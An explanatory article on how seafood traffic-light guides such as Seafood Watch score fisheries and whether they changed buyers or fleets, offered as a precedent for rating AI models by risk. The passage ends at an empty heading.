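# Traffic-light risk ratings for AI models: what seafood guides show about changing producers and buyers

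## What is a traffic-light guide, and how can a colour reach a producer?

A traffic-light guide is a public list that sorts products into three colours: green for those a buyer should prefer, yellow for those that are acceptable with concerns, and red for those to avoid. The best-known guides cover seafood. Conservation groups in the United States started publishing them in the late 1990s, and soon printed them on wallet-sized cards for use at the fish counter or in a restaurant. The organisation that publishes a guide, called the rater, grades each item by named criteria, such as the state of the fish stock and the damage done by fishing gear.

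A rater could grade artificial intelligence (AI) models in the same way, by the risks they pose. The companies that make the models would then have to decide whether a colour on a list is a reason to work differently, as fishing fleets have had to since 1998. Seafood guides are a useful precedent partly because they are old enough to have a record, and partly because the harm they rate falls mostly on someone other than the buyer. The colour does not reflect how safe the fish is to eat. Much of the risk from AI also falls on people other than the user. A person who uses a model to write software loses nothing directly if the same model helps a stranger break into a hospital's network.

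### The first cards

Carl Safina, who ran the ocean programme of the National Audubon Society, an American conservation group, published a guide for fish eaters in the society's magazine in May 1998. Seattle Weekly's *Scaling back* describes its categories, which ran from red ("most problematic") to green ("least problematic") and took account of fisheries management, habitat and bycatch (the unintended capture of other animals). Shark, swordfish, shrimp and Atlantic cod were red, while halibut and mackerel were green. Salmon was yellow, although Safina held that logging, agriculture and dams endangered it more than fishers did. A grade like this is hard to use to change producers, because a fishing crew cannot earn a green by its own efforts if a dam upriver is what endangers the fish.

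The National Audubon Society's *Audubon Seafood Wallet Card* (2004) had three columns, labelled Enjoy (green), Be Careful (yellow) and Avoid (red). Some fish appeared in more than one column. Yellowfin tuna was green if caught with pole or troll lines and yellow if caught with longlines. Bluefin tuna was red regardless of gear. Atlantic swordfish and scallops, both red in 1998, had moved to yellow.

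The Monterey Bay Aquarium's seafood guide in California grew out of a 1997 exhibition, when the aquarium's restaurant put out table cards listing which fish diners should seek and which they should avoid. Staff noticed that the cards kept disappearing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Monterey Bay Aquarium Seafood Watch turns 15* (2015). The aquarium launched a permanent programme, Seafood Watch, in 1999, and by 2015 it had printed more than 52 million cards in six regional editions. Audubon stopped updating its own card and sent readers to the aquarium's, according to Gulbrandsen's *The emergence and effectiveness of the Marine Stewardship Council* (2009). Other countries followed, and Clarke, McKinley and Ballinger's *UK Public Attitudes and Perceptions of Seafood Sustainability* (2025) reports around 200 guides worldwide, but few studies of whether they change what people buy.

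The colours are advice on what to choose first. Green is a Best Choice, to buy first, and yellow is a Good Alternative, for when no green option is on sale. Seafood Watch tells shoppers to "take a pass" on red for now. Each colour is based on a numerical score and a few rules that can override the score. According to Seafood Watch's *Developing our recommendations*, yellow can mean either a known problem that needs improvement or uncertainty about the effects on wildlife. A red rating can change. West Coast rockfish spent most of the programme's early years on the Avoid list, then rose to Best Choice in many fisheries once better management had let the populations rebound, the Los Angeles Times reported.

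### Guide, certificate and legal limit

In a guide, the rater decides what to grade. Seafood Watch assesses the seafood Americans most commonly eat, whether or not anyone in the fishery asked for a rating. It rates seafood by country or region, not by company or brand, so a careful skipper and a careless one in the same waters can share a grade.

Certification starts when a producer applies. The best-known scheme for wild fish is the Marine Stewardship Council (MSC), which the conservation group WWF and Unilever, then the world's largest buyer of frozen fish, set up in the late 1990s. In the procedure Gulbrandsen describes, a client, such as a fishers' association or a government agency, first goes through a confidential pre-assessment. If the client decides to continue, a certifier appoints a panel with expertise in fish stocks, ecosystems and management. The panel scores the fishery and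 issues a preliminary report for peer review and public comment. The certificate lasts five years, with an outside audit every year, and a separate assessment tracks the fish through the supply chain to the shop. An early criticism was that small fleets in developing countries would be unable to pay for all this.

By 2004, fewer than half of the fisheries that had completed the confidential pre-assessment had gone on to the full assessment, and nobody had to publish the results of the rest. A missing label may therefore mean that a fishery would fail, or only that it never applied. The Marine Stewardship Council's *A Decade of Change* (2026) puts the share of wild-caught seafood engaged in its programme at 20% by volume, so the label gives shoppers no information about the other four fifths. A guide can provide that information because a rater can publish a red rating without the producer's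 consent.

The rater lacks access to the producer's operations. Gulbrandsen wrote that ranking guides involve neither standards for fishing practice nor third-party inspections of fisheries. Seafood Watch now publishes its own standards, but the lack of inspections is harder to fix because a producer who has not applied for assessment has no duty to let the rater inspect its boats or records. An AI rater has the same problem with a company that does not share its test results.

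A legal limit applies whether or not producers sign up for it or buyers pay attention to it. A government sets a catch quota or bans a type of fishing gear, and a boat that ignores the rule risks a penalty. In practice these instruments overlap. Seafood Watch recommends certified products where the certifier's standards align with its own. The US government created a "dolphin-safe" label for tuna by statute in 1990, and Gulbrandsen reports that Mexico's tuna exports to the United States fell sharply after the labelling rules came in.

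### Four routes from a grade to a producer

A grade changes fishing only if somebody acts on it in a way that affects the producer. Individual shoppers could do this by not buying red-rated fish. The fishery would then sell less, or at a lower price, and change its gear to win them back. This works only if many shoppers use the guide, and it fails if the fleet can sell the same catch to people who have never seen it.

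A guide needs far fewer readers if it works through large buyers. A retailer or restaurant chain can drop badly rated items so that its customers never face the decision, a practice known as choice editing. Jennifer Dianto Kemmerly, then director of Seafood Watch, told the Los Angeles Times that a vocal minority of shoppers can start this by questioning shops, which press their suppliers, who then go to the producers. She had a stake in the programme, and her account is more a theory of how change happens than a measurement of it. But the aquarium has put effort into this approach, and Seafood Watch, whose original mission was to help people buy sustainable seafood, now also works with businesses and governments.

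A bad grade can matter even where sales hold up, because it may embarrass a producer in front of its staff, its investors or the press. "No one wants to be on our Avoid list," as Kemmerly put it. A company that competes for scarce engineers and outside capital has more to lose from that embarrassment than a fleet that sells anonymous frozen fillets.

A rating can also reach a producer through regulators and courts. A ministry can write a rater's criteria into a rule, a public purchaser can require a green rating, and a judge can treat a red one as evidence that a company knew of a hazard. A producer can also challenge a grade in court by suing the rater.

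Ratings of American lobster have reached producers by several of these routes at once. Safina's guide, the 2004 Audubon card and Seafood Watch all rated it yellow, but Seafood Watch changed its rating to red in 2022 because critically endangered North Atlantic right whales can become entangled in the lines between lobster traps and their buoys. Whole Foods and some other major retailers announced that they were pulling Gulf of Maine lobster, according to Whittle (2026), in *Appeals court says fishermen’s claim in lobster-defamation suit raises First Amendment questions*. One business, Bug Catcher, estimated that it had lost about 20% of its trade after the red rating, as Turley (2026) recounts in *All Wrong for the Right Whale*. That figure comes from the industry's side of a lawsuit, and it does not separate shoppers who switched from shops that stopped stocking lobster.

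Three lobster companies and two associations sued the aquarium for defamation. The industry said that it had made major reforms to protect whales since the yellow rating, and that other fisheries, including Canadian snow crab, were the greater threat. The aquarium held that the measures were still insufficient. A producer who believes that its rating fell while its practice improved has little reason to try again for a better one.

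The federal appeals court in Boston ruled for the aquarium on 9 October 2026. *California Group Off the Hook for Defamation Suit* (Simpson, 2026) explains that the court applied the group defamation rule, under which members of a large group have no claim over a statement about the group unless it targets particular members. The aquarium had graded a regional fishery and named no company. An AI rater could hardly rely on that rule, because a useful rating has to name the model, which identifies the company. The rater would need other defences, such as the aquarium's further argument that a rating is scientific opinion and not an assertion of fact.

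The red grade influenced retailers and, by one firm's estimate, sales, but neither effect is a change in fishing. Evidence of that change would be boats that adopted safer gear after 2022 and would not have done so under the existing whale-protection laws alone. On every route, a rating can prompt a response without changing what producers do, so both need to be observed.

| Route | Sign that someone acted on the grade | Sign that the producer changed because of it |
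|---|---|---|
| Individual buyers switch | Sales of red items fall against those of similar items without a red grade | The producer changes its practice after losing sales, and cites or seeks a better grade |
| Large buyers edit choice | Retailers or company purchasers drop red items, or write the grade into contracts | Suppliers to those buyers change, while similar suppliers to other buyers do not |
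| Reputation matters to staff, investors and the press | Employees, shareholders or reporters raise the grade with the producer | The producer changes although its sales and contracts have held steady |
| Regulators and courts take up the grade | A rule, purchasing condition or judgment relies on the grade or copies its criteria | The change follows the rule, and includes producers who had ignored the grade before |

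### Who the producer is in AI

In AI, the producer is the developer, the company or group that trains a model. A model is a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the system can produce useful text, computer code or images, or carry out tasks on a computer. Most people use a model through a product built on it, such as a chat application or another firm's software that sends requests to the model over the internet. The same model can be used in many products with different protections, so a rater has to decide whether the colour applies to the model, the product or the developer as a whole. Several bodies already publish AI risk grades, and they do not all grade the same thing.

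A developer's release decision covers whether to make a model available, when, to whom and with what safeguards. Safeguards are protections such as training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering for misuse and checking who gets access. A company can keep a new model for its own staff, offer it to selected partners, sell access to everyone, or publish the weights for anyone to download. If it publishes the weights, the model is called open-weight. The developer cannot recall the copies of an open-weight model, and people with the right skills can remove its safeguards.

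The analogy with fish is weak for open-weight models. A red grade this year can still affect how a fleet fishes next season, but a red grade on an open-weight model comes too late to affect that release, unless the developer expected it, and can only influence the next model.

Developers and outside testers run dangerous-capability evaluations to find out how much harm a model could do. They might set the model to break into a simulated computer network, or test whether it can solve problems that a person making a biological weapon would face. These tests measure what the model can do. It takes a separate judgment to determine how easily someone could get that help through a product with its safeguards switched on. Many developers also publish a safety framework, a set of rules linking dangerous capabilities to the protections they require. Because the developer writes these rules for itself,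 a framework is weaker than a certificate, which needs an outside assessor, and weaker than a legal limit, unless a law gives it force.

### Changing the product or changing the purchase

If a rater published a traffic-light rating of AI models by named risk criteria, would developers change how they train, protect or release their models? Or would the models stay the same while customers switched between them?

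A rating can change what buyers purchase, what producers make, both, or neither. For example, a bank may drop a red-rated model while the developer keeps selling the same model to firms that never consult the list. But if a few purchasing departments and one nervous board of directors read the rating, a developer may delay a launch or strengthen a filter, even though hardly any of the product's users have heard of the grade. Economists and health researchers call this kind of change reformulation when a food company alters a recipe in response to a label. Counting readers does not show whether it happened, so 52 million printed cards are no evidence for or against it. Testing for it requires comparing what producers did after they were graded with what similar producers did without a grade.

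## How does a seafood guide decide between red, yellow and green?

The scoring method determines which changes by a fleet can improve its colour. Seafood Watch (2020) published its method for wild-caught fish as the *Standard for Fisheries*, a document of more than 100 pages. It divides the harm from fishing into four criteria: the state of the target species, the effect on other species in the catch, the quality of management, and the damage to habitat and ecosystem. These criteria are divided into thirteen factors. Most scores run from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), but a few failures are bad enough to count as critical, which makes the overall grade red whatever the other scores are. This version, F4, took effect on 1 April 2020, and Seafood Watch does not appear to have replaced it. Separate standards cover wild salmon and farmed fish.

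### The unit of assessment

Each Seafood Watch colour rating covers one species or stock (a population that managers treat as a unit), caught with one type of gear, in one region, under one management body, so a single assessment can produce several ratings. If part of a fishery is certified to a standard that Seafood Watch accepts as equivalent to yellow or better, that part gets its own listing, and the analyst may assess only the rest.

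With a unit this narrow, a fleet can earn a different colour by switching gear. But the ratings are harder for shoppers to use, because they have to know how and where a fish was caught. Robert Jones, who directs work on aquatic foods at The Nature Conservancy, an American conservation group, admits he sometimes struggles to match a product in a shop to its rating, according to The Star's *Consumers are lost at sea as seafood sustainability grows more complex* (2026).

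### The target species

For the target species, the analyst scores abundance and fishing mortality, the rate at which fishing kills fish in the stock. The analyst compares abundance with two reference points, which fishery scientists calculate for each stock. The target reference point is the quantity of fish that would support the largest catch over the long term. The limit reference point is the quantity below which the stock has trouble producing enough young.

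Suppose a stock has a target of 100,000 tonnes and a limit of 50,000. At 105,000 tonnes it scores 5, provided a recent peer-reviewed assessment supports the figure and scientists do not dispute it. At 80,000 tonnes it scores 3.67, because that is above the limit and at least 75% of the target. At 60,000 it scores 2.33, and at 40,000 it scores 1. A stock that a scientific body lists as threatened or endangered also scores 1, unless newer or more local data contradict the listing.

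A government could make a poor stock look healthy by lowering the target, so the analyst also has to judge the target itself. Seafood Watch expects a strong scientific rationale for any target below about 35% of the stock's unfished size, and it treats repeated lowering of a target as a possible cause for concern.

Fishing mortality scores 5 if all fishing combined is probably at or below a sustainable level, 3 if it fluctuates around that level or is unknown, and 1 if it is probably too high. The criterion's score is the geometric mean of the abundance and fishing mortality scores, which is the square root of their product. A hypothetical crab fishery that scores 3.67 for abundance and 5 for fishing mortality gets √(3.67 × 5) = 4.28. Each criterion is green if its score is above 3.2, yellow if it is above 2.2 and up to 3.2, and red if it is 2.2 or below.

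A fleet can improve this score before the fish recover. If a depleted stock is still being overfished, both factors score 1 and the criterion is red. If catches then fall enough to let the stock rebuild, fishing mortality scores 5 and the criterion rises to 2.24, just inside yellow, even if the stock has not yet grown.

### Other species in the catch

The analyst scores every other main species on the same two factors and keeps only the lowest score. A species usually counts as main if it makes up more than 5% of the catch, or if the fishery causes about a fifth or more of its fishing deaths. Endangered and overfished species count at much lower levels. One rare turtle species can therefore determine the fleet's score even if the other bycatch species are abundant.

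Several fisheries often harm the same animal, and for marine mammals in US waters the standard has a rule for rating each fishery's contribution. American scientists estimate how many human-caused deaths each population can sustain, a number called potential biological removal. When all fisheries together exceed that number, a fishery that takes less than 10% of it still rates as a low concern. A fishery that takes more than half of it, or is a main contributor to the total, rates as a high concern.

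The last step is a penalty for waste. If dead discards and bait together equal or exceed the landed catch, the analyst multiplies the score by 0.75. Suppose the invented crab boats also catch an unassessed fish that is not especially vulnerable. It gets 2.33 for abundance and 3 for unknown fishing mortality, for a combined score of 2.64. The bait the boats use exceeds the crab they land, so the score falls to 1.98 and the criterion is red.

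### Management

Management has five factors: the strategy for controlling the catch, the strategy for avoiding bycatch, scientific data, enforcement, and the inclusion of fishers and others with a stake in the fishery. The analyst judges how effective each one is and reads the score from a table, without averaging. A fishery gets 5 only if all five are highly effective. Otherwise, if all five are at least moderately effective, it gets 4 when the catch strategy is highly effective and 3 when the catch strategy is only moderately effective. Ineffective data collection, enforcement or inclusion lowers the score to 2, and an ineffective strategy for catch or bycatch lowers it to 1.

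A catch strategy that fails outright gets a critical score of 0. This happens, for example, when a fishery clearly needs management but has none, when it breaks the relevant law, or when at least a quarter of its catch is illegal. The invented crab fishery has a highly effective catch strategy and moderate results elsewhere, so it gets 4.

### Seabed and ecosystem

The habitat score starts from the type of gear and the kind of seabed it touches.

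| Gear and seabed | Score |
|---|---|
| Gear that never touches the bottom, used for open-water species | 5 |
| Vertical line that touches the bottom | 4 |
| Trap, bottom gillnet or bottom longline, away from rocky reef and coral | 3 |
| Bottom trawl or scallop dredge on mud or sand; traps on boulders or coral reef | 2 |
| Hydraulic clam dredge; trawl on cobble or boulders | 1 |
| Trawl or dredge on deep-sea coral or living habitat such as eelgrass | 0 |

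Good protection of the seabed can add half a point or a full point. For example, closing at least half of the affected habitat type to the fishing gear adds a full point if seafloor maps, vessel tracking or observers can show that the closure works. Seafood Watch refuses to assess fishing with explosives or cyanide.

The analyst then scores how well managers protect the wider ecosystem. A high score requires policies that account for each species' place in the food web, and the lowest scores go to fisheries that are already disrupting that web. If the fishery catches forage species, the small fish that larger animals depend on, such disruption is scored as critical and makes the whole rating red. The criterion score is the geometric mean of the habitat and ecosystem scores. The crab traps sit on soft seabed and score 3 for habitat and 4 for ecosystem, so the criterion score is √(3 × 4) =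 3.46.

### Missing data

If a stock has no assessment, the analyst estimates how easily fishing could deplete it. Traits such as age at maturity, growth rate and number of eggs each get a risk score from 1 to 3, and their average is P. A second average, S, measures exposure to fishing, based on how much of the species' range is fished, for how many months, and whether animals survive release. Vulnerability is √(P² + S²), and anything above 3.18 is high. An unassessed stock with high vulnerability scores 1 for abundance, the same as a stock known to be depleted. Any other unassessed stock scores 2.33. Sharks, sea turtles, seabirds, marine mammals and corals count as highly vulnerable unless evidence shows that the particular population is doing better.

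Missing exposure data raise the estimate because the default values are mostly 3. For a target species with no exposure data, the defaults give an S of 2.8. A fish with a P of 1.4 would then have a vulnerability of 3.13, below the high category, while one with a P of 1.6 would reach 3.22 and be rated high.

Seafood Watch is also cautious when other information is missing or uncertain. If nobody records a fishery's bycatch, the analyst assumes that the fishery harms the species groups its type of gear usually harms, until data from that fishery show otherwise. If the type of seabed is uncertain, the analyst scores the fishery as if it operated on the most sensitive plausible type.

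Unknown fishing mortality is the exception, with a middling score of 3. When abundance is also unknown, the target species scores either 1.73 (red) or 2.64 (yellow). Rating unknowns favourably would reward fleets for not collecting data. But a clean fishery too small to pay for surveys can end up with the same colour as one with a known problem.

### From four scores to one colour

The final score is the geometric mean of the four criterion scores, C1 to C4, which is the fourth root of their product:

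final score = (C1 × C2 × C3 × C4)^(1/4)

Seafood Watch then applies rules that can lower the colour but never raise it.

| Rating | Final score | Red criteria | Critical scores | Further condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green (Best Choice) | Above 3.2 | None | None | Target species or management is green |
| Yellow (Good Alternative) | Above 2.2 | One at most | None | Misses at least one condition for green |
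| Red (Avoid) | 2.2 or less | or two or more | or one or more | Any one of these is enough |

The invented crab fishery has scores of 4.28, 1.98, 4.00 and 3.46. Its final score is the fourth root of their product, 3.29, which is high enough for green. But the fishery is rated yellow because its score for other species, 1.98, is red. A fishery with scores of 5, 2, 5 and 2 has a final score of 3.16, which would be yellow on its own. Because two of its criteria are red, it is rated red (Avoid).

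A geometric mean penalises uneven scores more than an ordinary average, which would give the second fishery 3.5, but high scores can still offset low ones considerably. On the number alone, a fishery with three scores of 5 and one of 1 would get 3.34 and be green, and one with two 5s and two 1s would get 2.24 and be yellow. The rules prevent both results, reflecting a judgment that different kinds of harm do not cancel out. An abundant crab stock, for example, does not help turtles that drown in the same gear.

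The extra condition for green matters mostly for fisheries with little data. A fishery might score 2.64 for an unassessed target stock, 3 for moderate management, and a perfect 5 for both other species and habitat. Its final score would be 3.75 with no red criterion, but it would be rated yellow because neither the target species nor management is green.

These rules also determine which improvements change a fishery's colour. Raising the crab fishery's management score from 4 to 5 would not change its colour. If the fishery cut its bait to less than the weight of its landings, the score for other species would rise to 2.64, the final score to 3.54, and the rating to green. It would also turn green, without any change in how it fished, if scientists surveyed the unassessed fish and found that fishing pressure on them was sustainable. That finding would raise the score for other species to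 2.56. A better rating is therefore weak evidence of better fishing until someone checks which factor changed.

### What turns fisheries red

Bycatch is the most common problem in the aquarium's own data. Zuercher, Boustany and colleagues (2025), in *Seafood Watch*, analysed the programme's scores for wild fisheries and found that bycatch caused low ratings both in the United States and abroad. Outside the United States, poor management and a lack of information about whether management worked also caused red ratings. The programme rates more than 80% of the seafood on the US market, so the pattern is broad, but the conference abstract gives no percentages, and nine of its ten authors work for the aquarium. Pelc, Max and colleagues (2015), in *Further action on bycatch could boost United States fisheries performance*, measured federally managed fisheries against the Seafood Watch criteria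 and, as the title indicates, also singled out bycatch.

The scoring method may explain part of this result. The target species gets one score, while the score for other species is the lowest among all those the gear catches, and the more species there are, the more likely it is that one of them scores badly. The finding is still useful to a fleet that wants a better grade, but it is weaker evidence that bycatch does more ecological damage than, say, trawling does to the seabed.

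Two red criteria can also have a single cause. In September 2022 Seafood Watch (2022) rated snow crab caught in pots in Canada's Maritimes Region as Avoid, with red scores for other species and for management. Both scores reflected the risk of entangling right whales. The same risk turned American lobster red that year. Two reds with a shared cause may be easier to escape than two unrelated ones. Bycatch measures can count as moderately effective while they are still too new to evaluate, so a credible new rule on fishing lines could lift management out of red and the overall rating to yellow before there was evidence that fewer whales were dying. A single crew cannot make such a rule, which usually has to come from regulators.

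### Drafting and updating

Seafood Watch revises its standards every five years (Chopin, 2020). For the first three years, analysts use the current version and note possible changes. In the fourth year, staff refine those changes with experts. In the fifth, they publish proposals, take comments from the public and advisory groups, and issue the new standards. A technical advisory committee gives scientific advice throughout. A group of stakeholders approved the 2020 version, and the next was due in about 2025 under the five-year cycle.

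In Seafood Watch's *Summary of Comments received during Public Comment 1*, several respondents wanted a clearer definition of a "conservative harvest strategy" for forage species, and a clearer distinction between a peer-reviewed stock assessment and one that a relevant scientific body has only accepted. Such wording can determine whether a stock scores 5 or 3.67.

The choice of criteria depends on values, and Seafood Watch states that its standards reflect the aquarium's conservation ethic. The fisheries standard doesn't score carbon emissions or the treatment of crews, though some campaigners now want buyers to consider both. It also doesn't compare fish with other food. Barton Seaver, a seafood sustainability expert quoted in the Associated Press story in The Star, says a yellow or even a red fish might be a better environmental choice than chicken or beef.

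Individual ratings change more often than the standard. Seafood Watch's *New and updated ratings and recommendations* (2025) lists batches released almost every month from January to October 2025, with a written justification for each rating. Taiwan's pond-farmed tilapia stayed yellow in its October update. According to the justification, the farms have shifted to ponds that discharge almost no water, but enforcement is limited and the farms use antimicrobials that matter for human medicine. Three colours are too coarse to show improvement within a band, so a farmer who improved without changing colour could point only to the written justification.

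It is less clear how active the programme is now. The same Associated Press story, which The Star ran in May 2026, reported that Seafood Watch had fallen silent, partly because of the pandemic, and was preparing a relaunch aimed at chefs. Given the run of updates in 2025, it had probably cut back its public campaigning more than its assessments.

### How other guides differ

Another rater can use the same evidence but set different cut-offs between ratings. Ocean Wise's *Seafood Watch Assessments* describes a Canadian programme that relies on the Seafood Watch standard but has its own scoring system.

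The Marine Conservation Society, a British charity, has its own method for the Good Fish Guide, which contains more than 600 ratings for about 130 species. *How our Good Fish Guide ratings work* explains that each rating covers a species from a specific area caught in a specific way, much like a Seafood Watch rating. The society rates wild fish on stock status, management and capture method. Capture method combines habitat damage, bycatch and harm to vulnerable species, which Seafood Watch divides between two criteria. The scale runs in the opposite direction to Seafood Watch's, so 5 is red. The society consulted on an updated method for wild fish until 13 May 2026.

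The guides differ most in how they treat a red-rated fishery that is trying to improve. Fishers, businesses and regulators sometimes set up a joint project to fix a fishery's main problems. If the society thinks the project is making progress, it may change the fishery's rating from red to Improver and stop telling people to avoid the fish, because it believes investing in a poor fishery is better than abandoning it. The society does not call the fishery sustainable until the project has dealt with all the key issues. Seafood Watch has no equivalent category, so a fishery in the same position stays on the Avoid list until its scores rise.

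## Did seafood guides change what shoppers bought or how fish were caught?

The early seafood guides relied on shoppers to influence fishing fleets. In 2006, a fairly good test at the fish counters of a Californian supermarket chain measured whether shoppers respond to the colours. The evidence on fleets comes mostly from individual fisheries that got a red grade and then acted on it, usually while campaigners, regulators or other graders were also pressing them.

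### Colour labels at the fish counter

Villas-Boas and Hallstein (2013), in *Are Consumers Color Blind?*, studied a chain of ten stores in the San Francisco Bay Area. The chain worked with FishWise, a non-profit that graded fish using the Monterey Bay Aquarium's criteria. It began piloting colour labels in two stores on 17 May 2006 and extended them to all ten on 4 September. In the pilot stores, the price tag of every product at the fresh fish counter showed a green, yellow or red label, the catch method, and whether the fish was wild or farmed. Until September, tags in the other eight stores gave only the name, price and country of origin.

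This made the colours more likely to affect purchases than those on a wallet card. The chain had already worked out which gear or region a fillet came from, so shoppers did not have to. They also had products of every colour to choose from. In an average week before the pilot, the two stores sold about 34 fresh products, of which 13 would have been green, 9 yellow and 11 red.

The two economists compared sales in the twelve weeks before the pilot with sales in twelve weeks of it, leaving out the four weeks in which the chain was putting the labels up. A plain before-and-after comparison would have mixed up the labels with the season. They therefore took the change in the labelled stores and subtracted the change in the unlabelled ones, a method called difference-in-differences. In its simplest form, the model is:

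ln(Q) = β × (labelled store during the pilot) + store-and-product effect + week effect + error

Q is the weight of one product sold in one store in one week, and β is the effect of the labels. The store-and-product effect absorbs anything constant, such as halibut always selling well in one neighbourhood. The week effect absorbs whatever happened in all the stores at once. The fullest version of the model also allows for prices, promotions and the mix of colours on sale, and gives these results:

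| Seafood | Estimated change in sales | Standard error (points) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fresh seafood | −15.3% | 7.6 | Only at the 10% level |
| Green | −8.8% | 12.3 | No |
| Yellow | −34.9% | 3.3 | Yes, at the 1% level |
| Red | −9.9% | 9.8 | No |
| Yellow, on a low-mercury list | −41.3% | 15.9 | Yes, at the 5% level |
| Yellow, not on the list | −19.6% | 47.1 | No |

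The percentages are logarithmic coefficients read as percentages, which slightly overstates large falls. Converted exactly, yellow fell by 29.5% and the total by 14.2%.

Villas-Boas and Hallstein had expected green sales to rise, red sales to fall, and yellow sales to land somewhere in between. Instead, yellow sales fell, and there was no clear rise in green or red. The fall in yellow was similar in all five versions of the model, from 31.1% to 34.9%. The fall in total sales, from 11.9% to 15.3%, is much less certain. Only the largest of the five estimates was statistically significant even at the 10% level, which the researchers call weak evidence. The estimates for green and red are too imprecise to show that sales stayed the same. Red sales could have dropped by about a quarter or risen by about a tenth.

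### Why yellow lost

A poster beside the counter may explain part of it. The poster listed green and yellow fish that were low in mercury and in PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals. The statistically significant fall in sales was among yellow fish on this list. The authors suggest that shoppers who chose a fish because the poster recommended it may have been put off when they saw a label advising caution. But the estimate for yellow fish not on the list is so imprecise that their sales may have fallen just as far.

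Sales of red-labelled fish may have held steady because the label gave shoppers no new information. The aquarium had been handing out its cards in the region since 1999. Shoppers who cared about overfishing had perhaps stopped buying red-rated fish years earlier, leaving only buyers who had already decided not to care. If so, the yellow label would have been the one that gave shoppers new information.

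It is also unclear why the lost yellow sales didn't turn into green ones. There may have been no green fish that suited the recipe, or the green fish may have cost too much. The chain's records showed what each store sold but not who bought it, so the researchers could not tell whether a customer had switched to another product or shop. They also could not find out whether customers had read the labels.

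### How much two stores can show

The chain told the researchers that it had picked the two pilot stores at random because it could not afford to start with more. But two stores picked at random from ten can easily differ from the rest. The pilot stores were in poorer areas, with a median household income of about $45,000 against $79,000 for the others, and they sold more fish. The method allows for such differences as long as sales in the two groups would have moved in parallel without the labels. A supply problem or a new competitor near one pilot store could break that condition, and the estimated effect of the labels would then include the resulting change in sales.

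The standard errors are also unreliable because only two stores had labels. Grouping errors by store, as this study did, usually makes results look more certain than they are when so few groups receive the treatment. The very small standard error for yellow may therefore understate the uncertainty.

They checked their result in several ways. It changed little when they dropped the two least similar stores or kept only the stores on the east side of the bay. The effect disappeared when they pretended that two other stores had been the pilot, shuffled the colours among products or moved the dates. Wine sales, which fish labels should not affect, did not change significantly. When they cut the data to four weeks on either side, sales of yellow-labelled seafood still fell by about 30%, but the result was no longer significant.

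The raw totals are much less dramatic than the model's results. Average weekly fish sales fell from 732 to 718 pounds in the pilot stores and rose from 541 to 551 pounds in the other stores. Yellow fish made up 13.3% of the weight sold in the pilot stores before the labels and 13.8% with them. Red fish's share rose from 17.8% to 25.5% in the pilot stores and fell slightly in the unlabelled stores. The model and the totals can both be right. The model counts slow-selling and popular products equally, so yellow products can lose a third of their sales on average without much change in the total weight of yellow fish sold.

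These shares aren't adjusted for prices or promotions, and they vary from week to week, so they don't show that the labels pushed shoppers towards red-rated fish. But fish populations depend on the total weight caught, and by that measure the pilot shows no sign of a shift away from the worst-rated fish.

Villas-Boas and Hallstein caution that the labels' effect could differ elsewhere. The chain's customers were richer, better educated and more environmentally minded than most Americans, so the labels might have less effect in other places. But many of them already knew the aquarium's advice, and labels might have a larger effect where the information is new.

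### What a million cards did

The aquarium checked early on whether its wallet cards were having an effect. After it had handed out more than a million, an evaluation completed in 2004 found that the cards had made people more aware of the problem, but it found no overall change in the market and no drop in fishing pressure on the species the cards covered. Jacquet and Pauly (2007) report these results in *The rise of seafood awareness campaigns in an era of collapsing fisheries* and credit the aquarium for checking. They note that the Marine Stewardship Council's annual reports of the time counted certified products but didn't report whether certification was helping the fish.

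The Bridgespan Group, an adviser to non-profit organisations, reached a similar conclusion in the same year after reviewing 30 organisations that ran market-based seafood campaigns. According to Villas-Boas and Hallstein, it found no significant change in buying practices or in fisheries policy for the vulnerable populations.

Both findings date from about five years into the Seafood Watch programme. Even if everyone who took one of the million cards followed it, the effect would be hard to detect in the national sales of a country of nearly 300 million people. Many depleted fish populations would also need more than five years to recover. The 2004 results are evidence against a large, quick effect from shoppers, but they don't rule out a small effect, or a later one through other buyers.

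National consumption figures are even harder to interpret. Jacquet and Pauly note that Americans ate more seafood per person in 2004 than in 2002 despite the publicity, but the guides told people which fish to eat and didn't ask them to eat less. Between 2003 and 2004, tilapia, which the guides recommended, rose from ninth to sixth among the fish Americans ate most. Jacquet and Pauly say this may have been because it was cheap or because it contains little mercury.

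Two decades later, most people in Britain still did not know their own guide existed. *An evaluation of the effectiveness of the Marine Conservation Society's Good Fish Guide* (Clarke, 2023) surveyed 2,409 members of the public, most of whom had never heard of the guide before they took part. It also interviewed 49 people with a professional or other stake in seafood. Clarke recruited some of the survey participants at public attractions and through social media and personal networks, which would if anything tend to reach people interested in the sea. Awareness in the whole population may therefore be even lower.

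The people Clarke interviewed knew the guide well. They thought it had little direct influence on what the public eats but a significant indirect effect. Clarke concludes that the guide has had "some limited impact" on how sustainably people in Britain buy seafood. The Marine Conservation Society, which publishes the guide, paid for the survey and had no reason to want a poor result for public awareness, which makes that result more believable. The indirect effect is less certain because the evidence for it is the opinions of people in the field, not records of what shops or boats did.

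### When the shop decides for the customer

Any indirect effect would have to come mainly through the companies that buy fish in bulk. In the Californian trial, the chain kept selling fish it had labelled red, and customers kept buying it. Villas-Boas and Hallstein expected profit-driven grocers to keep stocking red fish as long as people wanted it. According to a 2008 Greenpeace report they cite, all of the 20 largest American supermarket chains sold large quantities of the most unsustainable seafood.

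Whole Foods, an upmarket American grocery chain, went further in 2012 and stopped selling wild fish with a red rating. Other retailers and catering companies made pledges about which fish they would buy. Whittle reports that many restaurants and stores now use Seafood Watch to decide what to carry. This practice, in which sellers limit what they offer, is called choice editing, and it doesn't depend on shoppers reading labels correctly.

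The amount of fish involved is less clear. A chain whose customers care about the environment may have sold little red-rated fish to begin with, so dropping it would have had little effect on the chain or the fleets. Unilever, one of the largest buyers, fell short of its pledge to buy all its fish from sustainable sources by 2005. Jacquet and Pauly report that it reached 46% of its European fish products, and that the great majority of that was a single species, Alaska pollock. In 2006 Walmart, another of the largest buyers, announced that it would buy all its wild-caught fish from certified fisheries within five years.

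Both companies based their pledges on the Marine Stewardship Council's certificate rather than a traffic-light guide, but a buyer who follows a guide can also either help a bad fishery improve or buy more from a good one. Buying from a good one is quicker and safer, and it lets the company report progress even if no boat has changed how it fishes. The number of pledges kept is therefore weak evidence that fishing changed, unless we also know how the suppliers fished before the pledges.

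### Where the unsold fish goes

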